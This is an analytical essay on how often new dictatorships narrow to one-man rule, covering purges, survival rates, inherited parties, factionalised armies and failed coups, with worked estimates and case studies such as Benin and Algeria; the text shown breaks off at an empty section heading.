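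I think Sudduth's explanation of when dictators purge the military is the stronger one. Dictators who took office without a coup purge least in their first years, when their risk of a coup is highest, which is hard to explain if fear drives purges. But her data don't show what rulers believed about their own safety. An article in War on the Rocks applies the research on low coup risk to Xi Jinping's purge of General Zhang Youxia, previously regarded as a close ally. If a purge meets no resistance, though, observers will tend to conclude that the army was too weak to resist, so the theory needs a measure of that weakness taken before the purge.

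### Dismissal, exile, prison and death

In The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, Austin Matthews, who co-wrote the study of ruling bodies, describes a purge as a sequence of choices. The ruler first removes his target from power, then decides whether to leave him alone or to exile, imprison or kill him.

A rival left free can come back and take power. Karmal, the Afghan plotter who went to Prague, returned in December 1979 as the country's leader with the support of Soviet troops. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* doesn't divide its 31 purges by punishment, but an earlier study by the same researchers, *To Purge or Not to Purge* (2021), examines punishments in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. Their rulers purged 16 percent of the elite members. When they purged members of a regime's first generation, they tended to imprison them rather than execute, exile or simply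 remove them. A prisoner can't easily organise a coup, and his allies have less reason to avenge him than if he were dead.

In the later study, 191 of the 289 people belong to the first generation, but only 82 of them were key plotters. Rulers' preference for prison may therefore not extend to their closest partners in the coup.

At least 70 of the 466 dictators in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, or 15 percent, jailed or killed officers without a fair trial. Koga's figure of 37 percent is probably higher largely because it includes demotions and peaceful dismissals, although the two datasets also cover different years and rulers. Including these milder purges also helps explain why Sudduth finds so many in the first years after a coup, while rulers who jailed or killed officers often took years to do so, since dismissing a general is a much smaller step than killing him.

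*Purging militaries* (Sudduth 2021) introduced a dataset that covers 566 leaders in 116 countries from 1965 to 2005. It records the date of each purge, the victims' positions, and whether the purge was mainly peaceful or involved arrest, prison or killing. Sudduth's replication data contain 1,007 purges, an average of nearly two per leader. A researcher could use the dataset to estimate how often partners in a coup are later imprisoned or killed, but would first have to identify which victims had helped the ruler seize power.

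### An empty seat or a dependant

After a purge, the ruler can leave his victim's seat empty or give it to someone who depends on him. If Adan removes Dorr and Elek and leaves their seats empty, he saves their shares of the spoils, but Brem and Casto can still outvote him. If he gives the seats to his nephew and the head of his bodyguard, he controls three of the council's five votes, though the council is the same size as before.

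Pinochet gave Leigh's seat to General Fernando Matthei, so Chile's junta still had four members. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, President Mobutu dismissed his chief of general staff in 1996 after the general criticised his policy, and replaced him with a long-standing aide. Sudduth treats it as typical for a ruler to take the vacant post himself or give it to someone personally loyal. But Sudduth, like Goldring and Matthews, counts removals rather than the loyalties of successors, so their purge rates don't measure how often each kind of replacement occurs.

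Recent work pays more attention to ordinary dismissals and reshuffles. Baturo and Olar (2026) study these in dictatorships and conclude that autocrats' survival depends on more mundane management of elites than accounts centred on conflict suggest. A reshuffle can weaken a minister without expelling him, such as by moving him away from the officials he appointed. If such moves are common, purge rates leave out much of how leaders gain control over their partners.

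A ruler can also misjudge who depends on him. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in 1968 with two other key plotters, Generals Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small supporting role in the coup, persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning another one. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti, who went into exile and was assassinated in Kuwait. Al-Bakr later sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. That removed the two men who had shown they could overthrow a government. In 1979 Hussein forced al-Bakr to resign and took all his posts.

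## How early removals change the estimate

Al-Bakr held power for eleven years before a partner forced him out. Many rulers fall much sooner, without ever having dominated their partners. In Benin, officers seized power in 1965, 1967, 1969 and 1972. Geddes and colleagues recount that rival officers overthrew each of the first two military governments after about two years, and that the third returned power to civilians in 1970. The fourth coup brought Major Mathieu Kérékou to power. He survived several coup attempts in his first two years, then founded a party with a politburo of six close friends and gradually moved the most threatening officers out of posts from which they could attack him. He ruled until 1990.

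One of Benin's four military seizures produced a dominant leader, and that government was the only one of the four to last at least three years. Studying only rulers who lasted therefore overstates how often power narrows after a seizure. The estimate that 41 percent of first leaders gained personal power in their first three years may be too high, because it may leave out leaders who fell sooner.

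A *competing exit* is an event that ends a ruler's time in office before power has narrowed to him. New military rulers are especially exposed to such exits. When a few officers seize the airport and the presidential palace, the rest of the army tends to go along, whether or not it wanted a coup. Geddes and colleagues conclude that a new ruler's support may therefore be shallow, and note that coups by fewer than twenty men have occasionally succeeded. Sudduth, by contrast, treats a successful coup as a sign of strength that discourages the next plot. Both could be right, since a ruler who took power by coup may be safer than other new rulers but still much less safe than he would be after ten years.

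### How dictators lose office

Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. This count excludes those who died naturally or left office through a regular procedure such as an election, a vote of the ruling body or a hereditary succession.

| How the dictator lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
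| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any removal by regime insiders as a coup, so the first row covers ministers and party bosses as well as soldiers. Insiders removed more than twice as many dictators as all other causes combined. The people best placed to stop a leader from dominating them are therefore also the most likely to remove him.

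The share of all dictators that these 303 represent is harder to establish. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016) puts the unconstitutional share in Svolik's data at roughly two-thirds, but 303 is only 43 percent of the 708 entries in Svolik's leader file. Leaving out the 59 leaders who stepped down after an explicitly temporary term raises the share to 47 percent. Some of the remaining gap comes from leaders still in office when the file ended. Two-thirds is probably the share in some narrower group of dictators, and "a little under half" is a safer estimate for all entries in the file.

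Not all 303 removals were competing exits. Some of these dictators had dominated their colleagues for decades before a crowd or a foreign army removed them. Kérékou, for example, gave in to popular opposition in 1990, long after he had sidelined his rivals. To count competing exits, a researcher would have to match each removal with the leader's personalism score at the time, which the table does not allow.

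### The risk in the first year and later

According to McGovern, half of the dictators in Svolik's data lasted no more than three and a half years, but among those who served at least a year, the median was six years. The mean for all the dictators was 7.2 years, and about 10 percent lasted 20 years or longer.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how the risk of losing office changes. Half of the leaders who survived the first year were gone by the end of the sixth, or 13 percent a year if the risk was steady. On that assumption, 71 percent of them were still in office at three and a half years. Half of all leaders were still in office by then, so about 71 percent (0.50 / 0.707) must have survived the first year.

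| Year in office | Approximate risk of leaving, per year | Share of all leaders in office at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 2 to 6 | 13% | 35% |
| 7 to 20 | 9% | 10% |

These rates imply a mean tenure of about 7.3 years, close to the actual 7.2, so they seem roughly right. The departure rate is by far the highest in the first year, at 29 percent, although that figure includes caretakers who never meant to stay. The rates also cover every kind of departure, including natural death, which becomes more common as rulers age, so the risk of removal by colleagues probably falls more steeply than the rates in the table.

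Tenures are longer in the Geddes, Wright and Frantz data, with a mean of just under nine years and a median of five. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two projects treat very short rules. Svolik's file records leaders by the day, but the yearly personalism scores describe the situation on January 1. The scores are therefore most likely to miss the leaders who had the least time to dominate their ruling group. For example, a junta chairman who takes over in February and falls in November never receives a score.

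A falling risk of removal fits the account of established rulers in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, but the early loss of weak rulers could also produce it. Suppose half of all new rulers are weak and face a 30 percent risk every year, while the rest are strong and face a 5 percent risk. The average risk in the first year is 17.5 percent. After five years, most of the weak rulers have gone, and the average risk among those who remain is 9.5 percent, even though no individual ruler's risk has changed.

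### Whether personal control keeps rulers in office

The same doubt applies to the gap in tenure between first leaders with high early personalism scores, who averaged 14.7 years, and those with low scores, who averaged 7.8. Every leader in the comparison had already served three years, so the time they had left is more informative. The median was another eight and a half years in the high group and one year in the low group.

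The comparison groups leaders by their scores in the first three years and then measures how long they lasted. This avoids the common mistake of putting leaders in the high group just because they survived long enough to gain control later.

It still can't show that control *caused* the longer rule, for at least three reasons:

- The groups depend on the level of early personalism, not on any increase, so the high group can include leaders like Suharto who were dominant from the start.
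- A divided ruling group makes it easier for a leader to take control and also harder for his colleagues to organise a coup. He could owe both his high score and his long rule to their divisions.
- Hindsight in the histories that coders use may have raised the early scores of men who went on to rule for decades.

McGovern argues that control does prolong rule. In her account, a dictator can try to make his allies content or unable to remove him. A leader who shares power and spoils is likely to last until a setback leads the allies to prefer someone else. One who purges them angers them and runs a greater risk of a coup in the short term, but if he survives, he faces a weaker and more dependent inner circle. A purge deprives him of powerful supporters but also reduces the power available to any challenger, and she argues that it can help him, depending on the balance between the two. She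 gives the example of Stalin, who defeated first Trotsky's faction and then Bukharin's, and went on to eliminate much of the old revolutionary leadership.

The mechanism is believable, but examples of long-serving dictators are weak evidence for it. Suppose ten leaders purge their allies. Four fall at once in the resulting coups, and the other six rule for 20 years. Ten other leaders share power and last 12 years each. The leaders who purged their allies also average 12 years (6 × 20 / 10), so purging made no difference on average. But every leader who ruled for 20 years carried out a purge, so a historian who read only the biographies of the longest-serving dictators would wrongly conclude that purging allies helps leaders stay in power longer on average.

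A comparison of coups and autocoups has a similar weakness. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that leaders who entered office by coup lasted about 5.4 years on average. Leaders who carried out an autocoup, in which a sitting ruler illegally extends his own power or term, lasted about 10.8 years afterwards. But the coup leaders' average includes their first and most dangerous year in office, whereas the autocoup leaders had already survived in office and had enough support to break the rules successfully. Of the 106 autocoup attempts between 1945 and 2020, 86 succeeded. Leaders who were already strong may have been more likely to try.

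Control probably helps a ruler survive, because his greatest danger is a plot by his colleagues and command of the secret police should protect him from one. It is unknown how many of the extra years are due to control, and the gap between 14.7 and 7.8 years is best treated as a high estimate.

### Counting the leaders who fall first

A base rate for new ruling groups has to include leaders who don't last, regardless of why others do. The appropriate measure is the *cumulative incidence* of dominance, the share of all leaders who become dominant within a given number of years of taking power.

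Only a leader who is still in office and not yet dominant can become dominant in any particular year. Call the share of leaders in this position at the start of year t Sₜ, their chance of becoming dominant that year dₜ, and their chance of falling first eₜ. Then

Cumulative incidence by year T = S₁d₁ + S₂d₂ + … + S_T·d_T

where S₁ = 1 and each later share is Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ(1 − dₜ − eₜ).

Suppose 1,000 juntas take power, using invented numbers. Each year, 20 percent of the chairmen who are still in office and not yet dominant become dominant. Another 30 percent lose office in the first year, and 10 percent in each later year.

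| Year | In office, not yet dominant | Become dominant | Fall first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 350 | 70 | 35 |
| Total | | 370 | 385 |

After three years, 370 of the 1,000 chairmen have become dominant, 385 have fallen and 245 still share power, so the cumulative incidence of dominance is 37 percent. Any of the 370 who lose power later still count, because the estimate covers everyone who ever became dominant.

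Leaving out the 385 who fell gives a much higher answer, 370 out of 615, or 60 percent. A subtler mistake is to treat the fallen chairmen as if the researcher had merely lost track of them, which standard survival methods do by default. The calculation then assumes that they would have become dominant at the same rate as everybody else, and it gives 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). That is the share who would become dominant if, unlike in the example, nobody could remove a chairman and nothing else changed.

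A leader who is still in office but not yet dominant when the data end is a different case, because he may become dominant later. He should be counted in the yearly rates until the data end, but not recorded as a success or a failure.

The formula also shows that narrowing can become more common even when leaders are no better at taking control. If only 10 percent of the invented chairmen fell in the first year, and everything else stayed the same, 438 of them would become dominant within three years instead of 370. Coups have become rarer since the Cold War, and that alone could raise the share of new rulers who dominate their partners, because more of them stay in power long enough to do it.

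### A rough figure for all seizures

The published numbers allow only a crude substitute for the cumulative incidence. The calculation below uses figures from Geddes and colleagues, who do not make this estimate themselves.

About 165 of the 312 leaders who lasted more than three years were first leaders, and each of the 280 regimes had one first leader. On these numbers, about 59 percent of first leaders got past their third year (165 / 280). If 41 percent of them had gained personal power by then, and none of the leaders who fell earlier had, the share for all seizures is

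0.59 × 0.41 = 24 percent

This estimate is about one in four instead of two in five. The survival rate behind it, 59 percent, looks reasonable. The approximate risks calculated from Svolik's data imply a similar rate, with about 54 percent of all dictators lasting three years, even though those dictators include successors and caretakers. If the 312 leaders all belong to the group of 466 dictators whom Escribà-Folch and Timoneda follow, 67 percent of that group lasted more than three years. Applying that rate to first leaders would raise the estimate to 27 percent.

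Several assumptions could be wrong, and most of the likely errors would make 24 percent too low.

The most important assumption is that the 41 percent covers only leaders who lasted past their third year. If Geddes and colleagues instead calculated it for all first leaders, it already accounts for early exits, and the correct share is 41 percent.

Some leaders may also have gained control and then lost office before the third year was over. The January 1 rule makes this hard to observe, because an increase can appear only if a leader has scores on at least two January 1sts, and a leader who fell within his first year almost never does. A few leaders who fell in their second or third year probably did gain power first, and some of them may have fallen because their colleagues noticed and reacted.

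The count of 280 also includes regimes whose early years fall partly or wholly outside the data. Geddes and colleagues include every autocratic regime that existed between 1946 and 2010, so some began well before 1946. Iran's Pahlavi monarchy, for example, dates from 1925, and its first ruler had left the throne before the data start. The regime is in the denominator, but its first leader can't be among the 165. Similarly, a leader who took power in 2009 could not complete three years before the data end. Counting such cases as early removals makes early removal seem more common than it was.

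The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The alternatives in the second, third and fourth rows are guesses chosen for illustration.

| Assumption | Share of first leaders who gain power within three years |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 24% |
| 30 regimes began too early or too late to be counted | 27% |
| One in five of the leaders who fell early had gained power first | 32% |
| Both of these | 34% |
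| The 41 percent already covers leaders who fell early | 41% |

If about 68 of 280 leaders gained power, chance adds a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. A range from one in four to two in five is a fair summary, and the lower half seems more likely if the 41 percent covers only survivors.

The 24 percent figure may be too high because juntas that collapsed within months may be missing from the 280 regimes, for the same reason that their leaders have no personalism scores. Adding 20 such cases to the denominator would lower the figure to 23 percent. The figure also leaves out failed coups and groups that promptly handed over power, as does every rate drawn from these regimes.

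The 24 percent, like the 41 percent it comes from, includes any increase in personal power, not just one-man rule. It covers only the first three years. Some leaders gain control later, but few stay in office long enough to do so. Given the approximate risks above, only about a quarter of all dictators are still in office after ten years.

The figure also doesn't measure the chance that a regime ever narrows to one ruler. A regime often outlasts its first leader, and a successor can try to concentrate power himself, as Le Duan did in Vietnam after Ho Chi Minh.

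## Which ruling groups stay collective

The range from one in four to two in five averages over very different groups. Some new rulers share power with a party that has fought elections for decades, while Samuel Doe was a sergeant when he seized power in Liberia. The rate varies considerably with whether the group already has a party and whether its army is badly divided, both of which outsiders can observe before a takeover. Researchers have also studied failed coups, formal rules, oil income and foreign protection, but only the work on failed coups gives a usable estimate of how much a ruler's power changes.

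### Parties that existed before the takeover

Geddes and colleagues use a seizure group's history as a proxy for how well it can bargain with its leader as a single body, which nobody has measured directly. An *inherited party* is a ruling party that formed before the seizure of power to fight elections or a revolution. About 37 percent of new dictators have one. Among first leaders, 32 percent of those with an inherited party gained personal power in their first three years, compared with 47 percent of those without one.

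The reasoning is that an older party can punish disobedience. A deputy who votes against the party line can lose his seat and his career, so members learn to act together before they have to confront a dictator. The category excludes parties that a leader built around his own campaign, which often have little organisation independent of him. One example is Cambio 90, which Alberto Fujimori organised for Peru's 1990 presidential election.

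Leaders with an inherited party also gained less on the personalism index. The table gives average gains for first leaders, estimated from regressions that compare each leader with himself in other years.

| First leader's situation | Gain after three years | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited party | 0.053 | 0.089 |
| No inherited party | 0.098 | 0.163 |
| Highly factionalised army | 0.14 | 0.23 |
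| Less factionalised army | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In every row, the ten-year gain is about 1.7 times the three-year gain. A logarithmic curve gives almost exactly this ratio whatever its slope (ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66), so both columns probably come from a single estimated slope for each group. If so, the ten-year figures are not separate evidence that the gap keeps widening.

The index may also exaggerate the gap because it counts whether a leader founds a new support party, which leaders who inherited a party seldom need to do.

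An old party isn't always united. Uzbekistan's was divided into regional networks, and in 1998 Islam Karimov dismissed Ismoil Jurabekov, the most powerful network leader. Karimov reinstated him within months, after an assassination attempt that Geddes and colleagues treat as proof that Jurabekov's network could threaten Karimov without help from the others. None of the other networks could do so alone, and Karimov kept removing their members.

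Groups without an inherited party are just as mixed, including both juntas from disciplined professional armies and loose alliances of personal followers. Sorting groups this crudely tends to hide part of any real difference, so the effect of unity may be larger than the observed gap of 15 percentage points.

A united faction can protect its own members while everybody else loses power. In Iraq in 1968, officers from outside the Ba'th Party led the coup with the party's support. The plotters agreed on a Ba'thist president and gave the non-Ba'thist officers the premiership, the defence ministry and command of the Republican Guard. Less than two weeks later, one of those officers had joined the party and the rest were in exile, which left a much smaller ruling group but not yet a single ruler.

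### Armies with rival chains of command

Geddes and colleagues use the first leader's rank before the coup to measure how factionalised a military group was. Junior officers carry out many coups, but in a disciplined army they usually hand the top post to a senior officer, because they don't expect senior officers to take orders from a captain. If a captain keeps the post, the army probably has several competing hierarchies. The highly factionalised category includes regimes whose first leader was a major or below. It also includes regimes that began with a popular uprising, since a united army would normally have defended the old government or replaced it.

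About 15 percent of new dictators fall into this category. Among first leaders with a highly factionalised army, 54 percent gained power early, compared with 38 percent of other first leaders.

A leader's junior rank is good evidence that the army is divided, but a general may lead a divided army too. Colonels are especially hard to interpret because colonel was the highest rank in many armies at the time, and the data group colonels with generals.

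Rank was set before the takeover, so the dictator's later behaviour can't have changed it. But divided armies were common in newly independent states, where courts and civil services were often new too, and any of these conditions could have helped a leader dominate his partners. Two of the index's indicators, control of promotions and purges of officers, also depend partly on whether there are groups within the army, so a homogeneous army offers fewer chances for either.

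Divided armies also overthrow their leaders, as Benin's did twice in the 1960s. Region, ethnicity and generation divided that army, which in 1965 had about 1,700 men and only 43 Beninese officers. If the 54 percent figure for leaders with divided armies leaves out those who fell early, it could be badly misleading. For example, if 45 percent of these leaders last three years, compared with 62 percent of the others, then about 24 percent of new leaders in each group both survive and gain power (0.45 × 0.54 and 0.62 × 0.38).

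A footnote in the book makes this less likely. In it, Geddes and colleagues report that the 16-point gap between 54 and 38 percent is statistically significant at the 95 percent level. If they had counted only the 165 or so first leaders who lasted more than three years, the gap would have to be about 21 points to be significant. With all 280 regimes, it would have to be about 16 points, so the reported gap is borderline. Unless the test counted some leaders more than once, the conditional rates, and so the overall 41 percent, probably include many leaders who fell early. That favours the upper half of the range for all seizures.

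### Groups with neither feature

Geddes and colleagues publish no separate rate for the half of regimes that have neither an inherited party nor a highly factionalised army, but their figures allow an estimate. Only seven of the 280 regimes have both features, so the only unknown is how many of their leaders gained power early. The middle column assumes that half did, and the last column shows the range of estimates from none to all seven.

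| Ruling group | Regimes | Leaders who gained power early | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited party only | About 97 | 31% | 27–34% |
| Neither feature | About 141 | 45% | 43–48% |
| Highly factionalised army only | About 35 | 55% | 45–65% |

About four in ten of the regimes behind the 38 percent rate for less factionalised armies have an inherited party, which lowers the average. For a junta of senior officers with no party, 45 percent is therefore a better starting point. Excluding the party regimes also shrinks the gap between more and less factionalised armies to around 10 points. With only 35 regimes in the last row, chance could account for a gap of that size.

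Since about 1990, new dictatorships have been more likely to begin with a factionalised army and less likely to begin with an inherited party. Geddes and colleagues think this may help explain why personalist regimes have become more common. If so, the average rate of narrowing to one ruler since 1946 would be somewhat too low for recent groups, even if the effects of these two conditions haven't changed.

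### What a failed coup changes

Party history and a leader's rank are already fixed when a group seizes power, so they can't explain why power narrows to one ruler in one year and not another. A failed coup can explain the timing, because it exposes the ruler's opponents and shows the colleagues who stayed out of it that a rival faction nearly took their places. Those colleagues may prefer a stronger ruler to the risk of being replaced.

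The researchers who traced Muammar Gaddafi's turn against his council in Libya tested this explanation with data on 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. A dictator's personalism score rises by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 in a year when he survives one. The larger rise is about two-thirds of what a typical first leader gains in three years.

That comparison could mislead if rulers who face coups differ from those who don't. The researchers therefore also used a *synthetic control*, which builds an artificial comparison leader out of several real ones. The estimated effect in period t is

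Effect at t = P(t) − Σ w·P′(t)

where P is the score of the ruler who survived a coup, P′ is the score of each comparison leader, and the weights w add up to one. The method chooses the weights so that the weighted average follows the ruler's scores closely *before* the coup.

Suppose Adan scored 0.30 and then 0.32 in the two years before a failed coup. One comparison leader scored 0.20 and 0.22, and another scored 0.50 and 0.52. Giving the first a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third reproduces Adan's scores exactly. If the comparison leaders score 0.23 and 0.53 after the coup, the artificial leader, which is their weighted average, scores 0.33. If Adan scores 0.45, the estimated effect of the failed coup is 0.12.

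The real analysis covered 23 rulers who survived a failed coup and had no successful one within three years. The comparison group was drawn from 39 rulers who fell to a successful coup, on the theory that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds. After twelve months, the two groups differed by 0.06.

However, luck doesn't decide every coup. Every ruler in the comparison group eventually lost power in a coup, so some may have been weaker than their scores indicated. Weak rulers would have gained less control anyway, which would make the effect of surviving a coup look too large.

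A regression predicts a rise from 0.366 to 0.497 in the two years after a failed coup. The difference over whole careers is smaller. It is between 0.045 and 0.063 in the yearly models with the full set of controls in the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, and none of those estimates is significant at the 95 percent level. A failed coup may therefore mostly speed up gains that other long-serving rulers make gradually.

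The appendix also breaks the effect down by indicator, using two lists of coups. Except for promotions, the figures are percentage-point changes in how often rulers show the behaviour. An asterisk marks results significant at the 95 percent level.

| Indicator | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Control of promotions (scale from 0 to 2) | +0.24* | +0.16* |
| Purges of officers | +16* | +8* |
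| Control of appointments | +10* | +12* |
| Control of the security apparatus | +9 | +10 |
| New support party | +7 | +7 |
| Loyal paramilitary | +7 | +4 |
| Rubber-stamp executive | +2 | +6 |
| Control of the party executive | −3 | 0 |

Rulers respond mainly by changing who holds military and government posts. There is no sign that they gain control of the party's executive committee, which is consistent with soldiers taking part in nearly all coups.

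Two further tests make it less likely that every kind of violent threat leads to more personal rule. Personalism scores fall sharply after failed assassination attempts and then recover slowly, and they dip slightly after the start of a civil war. An assassin may act alone and expose nobody else in the ruling group, whereas a coup needs accomplices. If rulers only needed an excuse to take more power, a failed assassination should give them one almost as well as a failed coup.

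### Benin and Algeria after failed coups

Mathieu Kérékou's government in Benin began in October 1972 as a junta of junior officers who shared out the ministries with some attention to regional balance. Kérékou was a northerner, while two of the most important ministers, Captains Michel Aikpe and Janvier Assogba, were ethnic Fon from the south.

On January 21, 1975, Assogba led part of a commando unit in a poorly prepared coup attempt. It failed, and he went to prison. In June, soldiers shot Aikpe, who ran the interior ministry and had a following of his own. The official story was that he had been having an affair with Kérékou's wife. In November, Kérékou made his new party the only legal one. He also removed senior Fon officers, promoted northerners and built up a presidential guard with North Korean training.

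Kérékou's personalism score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 that year. Benin is an unusually clear case because scores are dated January 1, so the lower one comes from three weeks before the coup attempt and the higher one reflects what followed. But a rise of 0.42 is seven times the average effect, and Kérékou, a major with a badly divided army, was already the kind of leader who tends to gain power quickly.

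Houari Boumédiène took power in Algeria in 1965 with a 26-member council. By June 1967 a rival faction under Colonel Tahar Zbiri dominated the council, so Boumédiène stopped convening it and made decisions in his cabinet, where he had a majority. On December 10 he dismissed or reassigned five council members. Zbiri's coup attempt four days later failed, and Boumédiène then took direct command of the armed forces.

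Algeria's score rose from 0.43 to 0.59, but annual scores can't separate the power Boumédiène took before the coup from the power he took afterwards. The appendix reports no clear sign that scores were already unusually high one, two or three years before a failed coup. That check can't detect a power grab in the months just before the attempt, so some of the average effect may come from the grabs that provoked the coups.

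### Whether failed coups can make rulers share power

Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016). They see a failed coup as a credible warning that a leader must make real reforms to stay in office. In their data for 1950 to 2008, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that a dictatorship became a democracy, but the chance remained low.

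Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) re-examined this result in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, which lists the 13 transitions to democracy that followed failed coups in the original data. In six of them, a successful coup had also taken place recently. In another five, the ruler had lost power in some other way, such as assassination in the Dominican Republic and mass protests in Venezuela. Neither was true of the remaining two cases, Zambia and Madagascar.

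In Madagascar, the government had already scheduled elections when armed men seized a radio station in July 1992, and later reports identified the men as a preacher's followers rather than soldiers. In Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda had promised a referendum on one-party rule before the coup attempt of June 1990. Afterwards he went further and allowed a multiparty election, which he lost. Zambia is the only one of the 13 cases where there is a good argument that a failed coup pushed a sitting ruler to give up power, though Kaunda was already facing large protests.

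Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually strengthens the political course the government was already on. In Kenya, Daniel arap Moi used a failed 1982 coup to tighten his control of the state. In Burkina Faso in 2015, part of the presidential guard tried to stop a transition to elected government. After the attempt failed, parliament abolished the guard, and the election took place two months after the coup attempt.

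In most dictatorships, a failed coup helps a ruler identify and remove his opponents, which is consistent with both this account and the finding on personalism. The two differ over what the ruler was doing before the coup. On average, personalism scores fell slightly before failed coups, from 0.385 three years earlier to 0.36 one year earlier, and then rose. This is hard to explain if a failed coup only reinforces an existing trend. The Burkinabe case is still relevant to groups where sharing power has real support, because the failed plotters there were the ones who wanted to end it.

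### Rules that restrain a ruler and rules that reveal his weakness

A group that worries about its leader can write rules to limit his power before he becomes strong. Officers sometimes agree on term limits, compulsory consultation or a rotating chairmanship. Geddes and colleagues point out that such rules are enforceable when the group adopts them, because the would-be leader still needs everyone's support. The rules become harder to enforce later, when he needs less of that support.

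Regimes with succession rules could stay collective more often than others even if the rules had no effect. Suppose that 50 juntas have weak leaders and 50 have strong ones. Power narrows under 20 percent of the weak leaders and 60 percent of the strong ones, with or without a succession rule. If 40 weak leaders but only 10 strong ones accept a rule, power narrows in 28 percent of the juntas with a rule and 52 percent of those without. The rule seems to cut the risk almost in half, but the difference arises only because weak leaders accept it more often.

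According to the review by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, Anne Meng argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) that strong leaders rarely build institutions that could limit them. She counts founding presidents of former colonies as strong because they are popular, and leaders who took power by coup as strong because they control the security forces.

Yet Meng also thinks that rules can threaten a leader. Plotters have to agree on who will replace him, and a rule that names a successor settles that question in advance. Karimov abolished the vice presidency, which fits this view, because a ruler has little reason to remove a post that can't hurt him. Regular council meetings can pose a similar threat. They let allies watch the ruler, as in Boix and Svolik's theory, and Geddes and colleagues point out that if he cancels one, those allies have an obvious moment to act together.

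Some rules also take power from the leader immediately. In many military regimes, other officers insist that the new leader retire from active duty, which ends his control over promotions and postings. He cannot regain that control without every officer noticing. A promise to rotate the chairmanship in two years gives his colleagues no power in the meantime, and Augusto Pinochet did not keep such a promise to rotate in Chile.

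Choosing a leader who seems harmless is a poor substitute for rules. Young nationalists in Malawi recruited Hastings Banda, a doctor who had worked abroad for more than twenty years, because they assumed he had no long-term ambitions. He dismissed them from the cabinet after the founding election and ruled for over thirty years. In Bangladesh in 1975, junior officers freed General Zia from jail and made him leader because they doubted the army would accept one of themselves. He soon excluded them, and when some resisted, he had their leaders executed. In Egypt, the Free Officers invited the respected General Naguib to lead their government, but Colonel Nasser, who had organised the plot, ousted him two years later and replaced him as the candidate for personal rule.

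Careful power-sharing can also fail without producing a dominant ruler, as it did in Benin. The military government of 1967 appointed an ethnically balanced cabinet and included captains, lieutenants and non-commissioned officers in its inner circle, but another faction still overthrew it. Its successors tried a collegial council, which also failed. Officers gained little from a seat on the council if they couldn't promise that their own soldiers would obey it.

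Rules bind some rulers. When a dictator leaves and his regime survives, a coup is the cause in only about a quarter of cases. Deaths, party decisions and term limits that the inner circle enforces account for most of the rest. Geddes and colleagues don't separate those three, so the share that rules explain is unknown. The best evidence would come from leaders who accepted a limit while weak and later became strong enough to break it. If many of them still obeyed it, the rule itself probably helped restrain them.

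Rebel movements may be better at sharing power than other groups. A ruler needs an army strong enough to protect him, but such an army can also overthrow him. Meng and Jack Paine argued in 2022 that rebel regimes reduce this danger by sharing power credibly with the commanders who fought alongside them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda say their data support this, since rebel leaders are seldom among the rulers who move early to control the armed forces. This is weak support, because only about one in seven dictatorships began with an insurgency, so rebellion would seldom be the most common route to power among such rulers anyway. Rebellion was the most common route to power among the 13 rulers whose first move was to take over the party's executive committee. Some rebel leaders may therefore take control of the party first and the army later.

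### Oil income and foreign protection

Money from outside the ruling group's networks can make a leader less dependent on his partners. Matthew Fails found in 2019 that increases in oil income lead to more personalism. A ruler with oil can pay supporters without giving them control over policy or appointments. But oil also makes the presidency more valuable to anyone who might overthrow him, so in theory it could either increase or reduce personalism.

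The models of failed coups include oil income as a control variable, which gives a rough check on its role. Among rulers who survived at least one failed coup, a one-standard-deviation increase in oil income is associated with a personalism score about 0.10 higher, though this is significant only at the 90 percent level. Across all rulers, the figure is about 0.01 and could easily be zero. These models compare each ruler with himself over time, so they can't detect an advantage that an oil-rich ruler had from his first day, but they suggest that extra oil money matters little for a typical ruler already in office.

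The evidence on foreign protection is even less direct. Andrew Boutton found that defence alliances make purges of the elite more likely, apparently because rulers expect their allies to send help if a purge goes wrong. Adam Casey found that Soviet sponsorship helped client governments adopt measures to prevent coups. Neither study measures personalism, and a purge can strengthen a ruling faction without making one man dominant.

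Sierra Leone shows how foreign protection can help a ruler concentrate power. Soldiers nearly overthrew Siaka Stevens on March 23, 1971. Three days later he signed a defence pact with the president of Guinea, and the first of 200 to 300 Guinean troops arrived within the week. With foreign soldiers guarding him, Stevens paid the army to accept disarmament. He then gave its command to an officer from his own ethnic group, created a new paramilitary force and had parliament approve a constitution that he quickly amended to give himself an executive presidency. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.59. Because the failed coup and the arrival of the Guinean troops happened in the same week, their effects on the score can't be separated, but disarming an army that had just rebelled would have been far more dangerous without the troops.

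A foreign patron can also hold a ruler back, as Moscow could with Karimov until 1991. If the patron cares only whether the regime survives, it may accept a new leader, and the ruler's colleagues can then appeal to it against him. The Guinean troops, by contrast, protected Stevens personally.

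## Using the rates to forecast a new ruling group, with a test on juntas since 2020

Just after a coup, a forecaster usually knows the leader's rank, whether his group has a party and how it took power. Nobody yet knows whether he will survive a plot or find a foreign protector, as Siaka Stevens did. The three known facts are enough to choose a starting rate, as long as the forecaster first settles what the question means.

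### Settling the question

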